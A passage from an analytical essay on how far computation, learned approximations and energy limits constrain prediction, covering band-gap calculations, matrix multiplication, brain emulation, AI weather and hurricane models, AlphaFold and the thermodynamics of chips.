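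Reasonable accuracy now takes much less computation than it used to. *Band edges and d levels approaching GW accuracy at semilocal cost* (Nagai, Iwase and Shinagawa, 2026) describes a correction that typically adds 20 to 40 percent to the time of a fairly fast DFT calculation. The correction reduced the average error on 454 solids from 0.71 to 0.44 eV. The best GW methods are still 0.1 to 0.2 eV more accurate. For one 40-atom sample of a solar-cell material, the new calculation took 59 minutes, while a popular method that needs a moderate amount of computation had not finished its first step after 63 minutes.

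Since 2023, the computation needed for a good estimate has fallen much faster than the error of the best estimate. That is a short period, and nobody knows how accurate a better approximation could be.

Even an exact solution would describe only the material specified in the calculation. titotal points out that a real block of silicon contains unknown impurities and has a particular temperature and pressure, all of which can affect the band gap. Temperature alone can change it substantially. Nagai and colleagues found that treating certain solar-cell materials as perfect, motionless crystals gave gaps 0.5 to 1.1 eV below room-temperature measurements. When they included the motion of the atoms, the average error across 11 of these materials fell to 0.05 eV, although they put the procedure's uncertainty at 0.1 to 0.3 eV.

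### Hard problems with easy cases

titotal used the band gap to argue that a superintelligence could not count on finding a good enough shortcut for every calculation. Any limit on the accuracy possible in a given time is a mathematical fact, and cleverness doesn't change it. Several readers replied that the argument confused the hardest cases of a problem with the cases someone might need to solve.

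Computer scientists usually rate a problem by its worst case, the input of a given size that takes longest to solve. Every known method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, takes exponentially long in the worst case. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points in a computer chip design and proved it was the shortest. This took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. They could not have checked every route, but the points had enough structure for them to rule out nearly all the routes without checking them. A computer could have found a slightly longer route in minutes.

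Electrons can also be hard to simulate in the worst case. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to calculate DFT's missing formula exactly would also solve problems that theorists expect to be hard even for quantum computers. If the theorists are right, no method can be both efficient and exact for every material. But the proof uses electrons in specially arranged magnetic fields that don't arise in solar-cell design, so it gives little information about how hard silicon is to simulate.

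Readers also pointed to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, although simulating how a protein folds takes an enormous amount of computation. titotal replied that this showed only that the limit for protein shapes was higher than people had thought. Problems in different fields can have very different limits, and the band gap may depend more directly on the quantum behaviour that is hard to approximate. Both points seem right, since a useful problem may have a shortcut even when the worst case is provably hard, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show that every problem has one.

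How much this matters depends on whether the user can choose the problem. An engineer who wants a better solar cell doesn't need to calculate the band gap of every possible material to within 1 percent. titotal describes how researchers run rough calculations on thousands of candidates, discard most, use more accurate methods on the rest and make only a few in the laboratory. They can avoid materials whose properties are hard to calculate. A forecaster has much less choice, because they have to predict next week's storm even if its equations are hard to solve.

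### Exponents that fall and exponents that can't

Better algorithms sometimes reduce the exponent itself, which helps more as the problem gets larger. The clearest example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in large DFT calculations and most of the time in neural networks. The method students learn takes about *n*³ operations for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) traces the later reductions, which had brought the exponent down to 2.371177 by 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

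The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, and a computer has to write each one, so the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 2. Many mathematicians expected better algorithms to reach 2 eventually, but on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An exact value means that no future algorithm, even one invented by a superintelligence, can have a lower exponent for matrices in general.

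For tables with a million rows, an exponent of 3 means 10^18 operations and an exponent of 9/4 means about 3 × 10^13. But an exponent describes only how fast the work grows as the tables get larger, and the new method might need so many extra operations that it saves nothing on any table people use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof gave "no competitive finite matrix size" and did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* later supplied an explicit algorithm, but its guarantee is also about growth, so it may not speed up any present-day calculation.

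The lower limit can also be avoided in some cases, because it applies only to methods that work for any two matrices. Many matrices in physics consist mostly of zeros or negligible numbers. In some materials, distant electrons barely affect each other, and physicists have written DFT programs that skip those pairs. For large samples of such materials, the running time of these programs grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

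A weather forecast that gives a separate temperature for every cubic metre of air needs at least one operation per cubic metre. The only way to go below that minimum is to make the forecast less detailed.

### Matching a brain

Estimates for the brain vary even more, because nobody knows which of its details matter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses:

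synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal

At the low end, 10^14 synapses each carry 0.1 signals a second at 1 FLOP per signal, for a total of 10^13 FLOP/s. At the high end, 10^15 synapses each carry one signal a second at 100 FLOP per signal, for a total of 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. One data-centre AI chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s.

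Carlsmith asked about matching the brain's abilities, which software might do without working anything like a brain. Copying the brain's workings, known as whole brain emulation, could take far more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much in a 2008 roadmap, for several levels of detail.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s for one brain in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
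| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 |
| Electric currents along each neuron's branches | 10^22 |
| Proteins and their amounts | 10^26 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

A rough calculation supports the figure for electric currents. Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that the standard equations for a small piece of a neuron take about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 × 10^6 per simulated second. If modellers divide each of 86 billion neurons into 10,000 pieces, the total is about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of the roadmap's figure, and dividing the neurons into more pieces would raise the total to match it.

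The table covers 28 orders of magnitude. If tracking individual neurons is enough, JUPITER could in principle run one brain in real time, although moving data between its chips would probably slow it down. No computer that people could plausibly build could run an emulation that has to track single molecules. Most researchers in the field expect the necessary level of detail to be in the upper half of the table, because brains work reliably even though their molecules constantly jostle.

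### Predicting a particular person

A computer that matches a brain's abilities still can't predict what a particular person will do. Chess programs have beaten every human champion for years, but they can't predict a champion's next move, because that requires information about the champion as well as about chess.

Emulating a particular person would require measuring that person's own synapses, which no instrument can do in a living brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which updates the 2008 roadmap, treats computing as one of three requirements, along with recording the activity of neurons and mapping how they connect.

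Without a scan, a machine would have to infer a person's brain from their behaviour. titotal imagines an AI system that chats with an employee for a week and then gets one guess at their password. It could learn the person's native language and rough age, which would make some passwords more likely than others. To get much further, it would have to work out which possible brains would have typed those messages. Suppose each of 100 billion neurons is either on or off, and the employee's brain could differ from a standard brain only in a known 1 percent of them. There would still be 2^1,000,000,000 possible brains. The machine would also have to consider what else had affected the person that week, such as a bad night's sleep or an argument with the boss.

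No one would search those possibilities one at a time, and people guess each other's reactions fairly well without thinking about neurons. But some facts can't be inferred from the conversation. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and the cat's previous owner chose that name, even a perfect emulation of the employee's parents wouldn't explain the choice.

### Societies and history

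In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many operations it would take to simulate all the human minds that have ever existed:

10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom estimated that simulating every human life would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying his figures gives about ten times as much, 10^34 to 10^37, but a factor of ten matters little in such a rough estimate. JUPITER would need nearly 500 million years for the low end of the recalculated range. Bostrom was considering much larger computers, and thought one with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to run the whole simulation in far less than a second.

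Bostrom's estimate leaves out the physical world. He argued that simulating the whole environment down to the quantum level would be infeasible, but that a simulator could omit most of the detail and fill it in whenever a simulated person looked through a microscope. This would be enough to convince the simulated people that their world was real, but a forecaster needs the details to match the real ones. Bostrom's simulators could also start their history however they liked and let it run, even if it produced wars and inventions that never happened here.

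Forecasting the next year of the real world by simulating everyone alive would mean simulating 8 × 10^9 brains. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s just to keep pace with events, or one AI chip per person. The whole year would take about 2.5 × 10^32 operations.

A much simpler model might treat each person as a short list of facts, such as age, job and home town, with a few rules for how they change. If updating one person takes 1,000 FLOP for every simulated hour, simulating the whole population for a year takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, which one chip could do in 70 seconds. The number of operations would rise sharply if anyone could affect anyone else, because eight billion people form 3 × 10^19 pairs. But most people regularly deal with no more than a few hundred others, so a modeller can ignore nearly all the pairs.

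Simulating every brain would take about 10^15 times as many operations as this simple model. Nobody knows how much of the extra detail would improve a forecast of an election or a recession. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a formula with four pieces of information did nearly as well as methods that could use thousands, which suggests that extra detail may help little unless it is the right detail.

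## How much learned approximations save

A learned approximation is one way to find out which details matter. It is a model trained on data, or on the output of simulations, to give similar results with less computation. Weather forecasting is the best place to measure the saving, because forecasting centres run physics-based and AI models side by side every day and then check both against the actual weather.

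### Learning from past weather

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by applying data assimilation to decades of old measurements. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how they trained it:

1. Give a neural network two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, from the years 1979 to 2022.
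2. Have it predict the state six hours later.
3. Compare the prediction with the record, and adjust the network to reduce the average squared error.
4. Repeat this 260,000 times, with 16 examples each time.
5. Make the network forecast from its own predictions, at first 6 hours ahead and eventually 72, so that it learns to cope with its own errors.

A ten-day forecast then takes 40 steps of six hours, compared with 1,920 steps of 7.5 minutes in ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model needs short steps to keep air from skipping over cells. The network can use longer steps because it takes in a much wider area at once and has learned where the air in it usually goes.

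### Energy per forecast

AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics chip. ECMWF (2025) estimates that it uses roughly 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based model, and a rough calculation supports this. At 400 watts, the chip uses about 0.017 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per forecast. The physics-based model takes about 46 minutes on 64 linked computers to make a 15-day forecast. If each computer draws 600 watts, ten days of that forecast use about 20 kWh, or 1,200 times as much.

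Some of that saving comes from the coarser grid. The physics-based model uses cells 9 kilometres wide, and by the rule of eight, widening them to 28 kilometres would cut its computation by a factor of about 30. The remaining factor of roughly 30 comes from the learning itself and from more efficient chips.

American figures fit this split. NOAA (2025) reports that its AI model needs 0.3 percent of the computing of its conventional one, or about 330 times less, but its grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide instead of 13. The wider cells alone would account for a factor of ten. For NOAA's sets of 31 forecasts, the AI version needs 9 percent of the computing, or only 11 times less, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The conventional version already used cells about 25 kilometres wide, so a coarser grid could save little.

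AIFS's coarser grid is still a saving if its forecasts are as good. ECMWF found that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent.

### Paying for the training

These comparisons leave out training. In *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) found no published measurements of energy use per forecast for any weather system, AI or conventional, so they estimated it from running times and the chips' rated power. By their method, GraphCast uses about 0.0022 kWh for a ten-day forecast, but training it took about 2,900 kWh, and training Pangu-Weather took about 62,000 kWh.

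The overall saving therefore depends on how often people use the trained model. If *C* is the energy of one conventional forecast, *T* the energy of training, *c* the energy of one AI forecast and *n* the number of forecasts, then

saving = *C* / (*T*/*n* + *c*)

With 20 kWh for the conventional forecast and the figures for GraphCast, the formula gives:

| Ten-day forecasts from one trained model | Energy compared with the conventional model |
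|---|---|
| 1 | 145 times more |
| 1,460 (four a day for a year) | 10 times less |
| 73,000 (50 each time) | about 480 times less |
| 1.46 million (1,000 each time) | about 4,800 times less |

The energy saving can't exceed a factor of about 9,000, however many forecasts the model makes. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year, including training. Much larger estimates usually exclude training. *FourCastNet* (2022), the paper introducing an early AI model, estimated that the model used 12,000 to 24,000 times less energy per forecast than ECMWF's model.

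None of these figures includes failed experiments or the energy used to produce ERA5. Many AI models share ERA5, so only part of that energy should be counted toward each one, but a system with no such archive would have to spend the energy to produce one.

Narrow questions can take even less computing to answer. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) describes a small learned model that predicts up to two years ahead whether the tropical Pacific will be in its warm phase (El Niño), its cool phase or neither. One two-year run of a conventional model used an estimated 887 kWh, while fifty of the learned models together used 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy. But the conventional run also simulated two years of weather for the whole planet, which the learned models do not do.

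### Accuracy and hurricanes

The AI models are also more accurate by many measures. Colfescu and colleagues compared five-day forecasts of a standard indicator of large pressure patterns with a guess of the average for the time of year. The squared error was about 11 percent of the guess's for GraphCast and about 14 percent for ECMWF's physics-based model.

Hurricanes are harder to forecast because winds across a whole ocean steer the storm, while its strength depends on processes near its core, which forecasters used to simulate with separate, finer-grained models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model that forecasts both the storm's path and its strength. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. In tests on past storms, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, roughly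 the improvement that previously took a decade. *Nature* published the results in August as *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026).

The model makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so the developers now run 1,000 forecasts for each storm. It predicts storm strength well with cells 28 kilometres wide, which surprised scientists who had thought this needed a much finer grid. A smaller version with 111-kilometre cells also does well, and the developers say nobody fully understands why. One likely reason is that the network learns from storm records which large patterns go with which wind speeds, so it can estimate the winds near the core without simulating them.

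Forecasts of new storms are a stronger test because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit them. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones, and a method that combines several models did better than either.

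In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

The 30 percent figure probably overstates the model's advantage over human judgment. Lowry explains that the official forecasters deliberately change their predictions slowly, giving up some accuracy so that people planning evacuations don't have to react to every change in the forecast. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and specialists have to decide which to trust.

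An extra day of warning is valuable, but it falls well within the existing limits on weather prediction.

### AlphaFold and problems without an archive

AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, shows how much computation can be saved when people want only the end result. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulating the folding means following thousands of atoms through steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Around 2010, a supercomputer called Anton, with 512 chips designed for this job, could simulate about 16 microseconds of a small protein's motion per day. At that rate, simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold would have taken two months. AlphaFold can predict the final shape of a medium-sized protein in about a minute on one graphics chip. The simulation would have used more than 10^7 times as many chip-minutes, though the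 comparison is rough because the chips are very different.

In the 2020 round of a regular contest to predict unpublished protein shapes, AlphaFold's typical error was about 10^-10 metres, the width of an atom. The next best entry's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold doesn't show the steps by which a protein chain folds, and it is weaker on proteins that have more than one stable shape. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it on about a hundred proteins known to switch between two folds. In 94 percent of its predictions, it found one fold and missed the other. It also often predicts the effects of single mutations poorly.

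The dispute that began with titotal's essay on the band gap is about whether other fields can expect success like AlphaFold's. AlphaFold had two kinds of data that are available for few other problems. The first was about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured, at very roughly $100,000 each, or $17 billion in all. The second was the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so these sequences indicate which parts are close together. A newly invented solar-cell material has no such relatives, and one widely used collection of measured band gaps has only about 4,600 entries.

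Some of titotal's critics added that natural proteins may be unusually easy cases, because evolution tends to remove chains that don't fold reliably. This supports titotal's caution about expecting the same success in other fields.

Researchers can sometimes calculate the missing data. In 2025 Microsoft researchers calculated very accurate energies for tens of thousands of small molecules, then used them to train a network called Skala to supply the formula that DFT lacks. For small molecules, Skala came close to the accuracy of the original calculations. This is a good reason to think AlphaFold's success can extend to problems where small cases can be calculated accurately and large cases follow the same rules. For problems with neither measurements nor small cases that can be calculated, AlphaFold provides little evidence about whether a learned approximation would work.

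### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that for some systems, the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow their rules step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he adds that any such system must contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict without following every step. He thinks brains survive by using these pockets, and that a larger brain could use more of them.

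His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight possible colourings of these three cells, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. Some produce patterns that look random however long they run.

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining could make such systems predictable. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks exactly. They eventually found one for 240 of the 256 rules, using blocks of up to four cells. These included rule 110, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system can therefore be irreducible in full detail and still have a summary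 that is easy to predict.

The summary may not be very useful, though. Under rule 146, a cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if only its left or only its right neighbour is. If we group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all its cells are, then three steps later a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. This coarse rule is exact, and anyone can predict its results without a computer, because every run of black blocks loses one block at each end every three steps. But in a random starting row only one block in eight is black, and after nine steps fewer than one in a million are. The coarse description is then an almost blank row, while the individual cells keep changing in a complicated way.

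Israeli and Goldenfeld's result supports Wolfram's claim that shortcuts exist even in irreducible systems, but a shortcut may predict only things that nobody wants to know. Their method required the coarse rule to be exactly right. A forecaster can accept some error, so there should be many more usable shortcuts than they counted. The weather models seem to use some good ones. Nobody has a method for telling in advance whether a particular question can be answered with a shortcut.

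### Storms missing from the training data

A learned shortcut can also stop working outside the conditions it was learned in. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed. They then used both versions to forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

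The two versions forecast global weather about equally well overall. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, because it did not extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data. Very strong storms are so rare that an overall accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that left out strong storms from only one region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A model may therefore handle an event that is new to one place if similar events have happened elsewhere, but an event without any precedent is much harder. The experiment used one fairly early model, and newer ones may extrapolate better, though they learn in broadly similar ways.

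AI models often forecast strong storms as too weak, even when their training data includes strong storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe this as a persistent tendency. Training to reduce squared error encourages weak forecasts. Suppose 40 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal odds. Forecasting 20 millimetres for both gives half the average squared error of picking one town, even though neither will get 20. ERA5 also shows the strongest storms as weaker than they were.

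Both problems seem fixable. Lowry reports that a simple correction cut the ECMWF model's error in storm strength by about two-thirds in tests on 2025 storms. DeepMind's model avoids much of the problem by learning from separate storm records and producing many distinct forecasts instead of one average.

### Negative rain and warmer climates

A neural network can break physical laws that are built into the equations of physics-based models. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from one type of cloud than from all clouds together. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this with a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero and calculates the rain from that type of cloud as a fraction of the total. The change also made the rain forecasts more accurate, but it did not force the model to conserve mass or energy.

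Small violations of conservation laws matter more in long simulations. If a model added 0.001 percent to the mass of the air at each six-hour step, a ten-day forecast would end with 0.04 percent too much air. After a century, the planet would have more than four times as much air as it started with.

Climate change is another difficulty for learned models, because the future may not resemble their training data. In 2024 Thomas Rackow and colleagues tested three AI weather models on simulated weather from a world 2.9°C warmer. The forecasts were still skilful, which suggests that weather over a few days follows much the same patterns in a warmer world. But two of the models drifted towards the colder conditions in their training data. This drift does limited harm to a one-week forecast, but it could ruin a projection for 2100.

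Combining learned and conventional parts is safer but saves less computing. Colfescu and colleagues describe a climate model with a learned atmosphere and a conventional ocean. Replacing the atmosphere cut the computing by only about half, because the other parts ran no faster.

### The simulations behind the approximation

Most AI weather models also depend on the physics-based models they outperform, for training data such as ERA5 and for the starting state of each forecast. DeepMind's model and most others get that starting state from ECMWF's data assimilation, according to the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026). Even systems that forecast directly from observations will still need training data.

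This is a serious obstacle for very detailed models. A training set needs thousands of days of weather, and at one-metre spacing JUPITER would take 37,000 years to simulate one day.

Small samples are feasible, however. One square kilometre is about a 500-millionth of the Earth's surface, so JUPITER could in principle simulate a day of the air above it in about 40 minutes. A thousand such samples would take less than a month. A network could learn from these samples how small eddies affect the surrounding air on average, and supply those averages to a coarser global model.

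### How much to subtract from an estimate

These cases suggest the following savings, in orders of magnitude of computing or energy.

| Target | Credible saving | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather, compared with physics on an equally coarse grid | 1 to 1.5 | Before counting training |
| Global weather, compared with physics on a finer grid | 1 to 3.5 | Training included, with at least thousands of forecasts from each trained model |
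| Phase of El Niño | 3 to 4 | No other output needed |
| Final shape of a natural protein | About 7 | Related proteins available, folding process not needed |
| Climate under new conditions | About 0.3 so far | Learned atmosphere, conventional ocean |
| Events or systems without data or calculable examples | 0 | Until someone produces the data |

Learned approximations save the most when people need only a small part of a full simulation's output and have many past examples of that part. A superintelligence would probably find shortcuts that people have missed, so these figures are not upper limits. Someone who claims a larger saving should be able to identify the training data and explain why the new case resembles it.

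An estimate can also easily count the same saving twice. Suppose someone estimates the computing for a weather model with 9-kilometre cells, then reduces the figure 30-fold by switching to 28-kilometre cells. AIFS uses 1,000 times less energy, but the wider cells already account for about 30-fold of that saving. The estimate can therefore be reduced only about another 30-fold, before including the energy for training.

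## How much energy the computing takes

Even with approximation, an estimator must perform some number of operations. Dividing that number by the operations a chip performs per joule gives the energy needed. Estimating the room temperatures in the imagined city took 0.03 joules. A weather model with one-metre resolution that keeps pace with the real weather would need 13 million JUPITER supercomputers, which would draw about 2 × 10^14 watts, some 60 times the world's electricity use. Better chips will lower such figures, but physics limits how far ordinary computers can improve.

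### The least energy that can erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A box with a single gas molecule and a partition in the middle can store one bit. The molecule stands for 0 in the left half and 1 in the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. One way is to take out the partition and push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle.

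The molecule presses on the piston with a pressure of *kT*/*V*. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *V* is the volume. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from *V* to *V*/2 gives

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

If the piston moves slowly, the molecule stays at the temperature of its surroundings, so all this work leaves the box as heat. No other mechanism can release less heat, because erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the box by *k* ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

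At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Cooling the chip to 3 kelvins makes the limit a hundred times lower but saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator has to release at least 100 joules into a room at 300 kelvins for every joule it takes from the chip. Only colder surroundings would reduce the total. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced aliens might be lying dormant until the universe cools.

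### What the best chips do with a joule

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went into full production in 2026. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the power for the rest of the data centre.

| Size of each number | Rated operations per second | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
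| 8 bits | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

These are rated peaks, and large AI jobs typically reach a third to a half of them. Shorter numbers take less energy because the size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Neural networks can use short numbers, but physics simulations usually need 32 or 64 bits. On its standard 64-bit test, JUPITER does about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/J, roughly a hundredth of Rubin's 8-bit figure. An estimate of a physics simulation's energy use based on an AI chip's rating could therefore be too low by a factor of 100.

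An 8-bit operation on Rubin takes about 1.4 × 10^-13 joules, or 140 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). If it erases ten bits, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-20 joules, about five million times less. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects estimates of where the energy goes in CMOS, the technology in nearly all present chips.

| Action | Femtojoules |
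|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, as much energy as 500 operations on it. It takes this much because a wire has to fill with charge before it can carry a signal. Charging it takes an energy of ½*CV*², where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge the wire holds per volt. A one-centimetre wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-12 farads, so at 0.7 volts the formula gives 490 femtojoules, close to the table's figure for crossing a chip. Transistors have shrunk, but Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a wire per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

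AI chips use little energy per operation because they use each number they fetch many times. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers means fetching 2 million numbers and doing about 2 billion operations. The fetching takes about 0.00016 joules and the arithmetic about 0.0003. Adding two lists of a million numbers takes the same amount of fetching but only a million additions, so over 99 percent of the energy goes into moving data. Weather models are closer to the second case.

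Reliability also takes energy. If an energy barrier of only *kT* ln 2 held a bit in place, random heat would flip it almost constantly. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(−*E*/*kT*) for a barrier of height *E*. NVIDIA's older H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If each transistor had one chance to fail per cycle, barriers of 60 *kT* would allow about one error every nine days. A barrier that high is 87 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary chip turns nearly all of that energy into heat at every switch.

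Ho and colleagues combined plausible minimums for transistors, wires and voltages to estimate how energy-efficient CMOS chips could become. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. They put this at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, after adjusting for the H100's longer numbers. The Rubin data centre, running at 4 bits, is still about 340 times less efficient than the estimate. Some of the recent progress has come from using numbers with fewer bits, and designers can't go far below four.

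### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure, and most ordinary logic erases. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and if the output is 0, three different inputs could have produced it. Reversible gates keep enough information to run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that such gates can carry out any computation:

1. Run the computation and keep every intermediate result.
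2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns the intermediate memory to its original state.

In principle, a reversible computation needs energy only to set the inputs and write the answer. However, it takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary one and a lot more memory.

Sandberg and colleagues describe two remaining uses of energy. A computer has to correct errors, which means erasing the record of what went wrong. It also has to start with blank memory, and blanking each bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove that a machine supplied with blank memory can record information while releasing arbitrarily little heat, but this doesn't count the energy used to blank the memory beforehand.

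A very detailed model might store six 32-bit numbers for each of the 10^44 molecules in the air, or 2 × 10^46 bits in total. Just erasing that memory once would take about 5.5 × 10^25 joules, as much energy as half a million years of the world's electricity at the present rate.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly. Charging a wire gradually wastes less energy, and taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth. But a chip that runs ten times slower does a tenth of the work, so keeping the same overall speed takes ten times as many chips. Reversible computing could therefore save a great deal of energy for someone who has many chips and can wait for results. Nobody has yet built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones, and Ho and colleagues leave the idea out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign.

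### Forethought's ceiling for the Earth

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a short research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The note combines chip efficiency with the energy available on Earth. It starts from 10^13 FLOP/J and puts the limit without reversible computing at 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude higher. It then adds five orders of magnitude for making more chips and powering them with sunlight. Forethought calls the note rough, and each assumption needs checking.

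The starting figure was generous for early 2025 but suits the Rubin chips, if the numbers are only 4 or 8 bits long.

The limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J assumes that one operation erases ten bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so at least eight bits are erased, and Forethought allows two more for the steps in between. Real circuits erase far more. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very lean 4-bit multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation. At their lowest energy per switch, that gives 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J, about 30 times below Forethought's figure, before counting any wires. Chips may never get near 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J without some reversible design, so that figure is best treated as an upper limit.

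In its estimate for chip production, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and thought it might grow a hundredfold. Much of that growth may already have happened. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts (3.5 × 10^12 watts), so AI's share would be close to 1 percent. It would have to grow another 10 to 30 times to reach Forethought's maximum.

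Even if solar panels covered the whole planet, they could not raise the energy people capture 3,000-fold. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, so that increase would require 6 × 10^16 watts. Sunlight delivers about 9 × 10^16 watts to the Earth's surface, and good panels turn about a quarter of it into electricity. The factor of 3,000 is more reasonable if it applies only to electricity, which gives 10^16 watts, but panels would still have to cover about 40 percent of the Earth, which is more than all the land.

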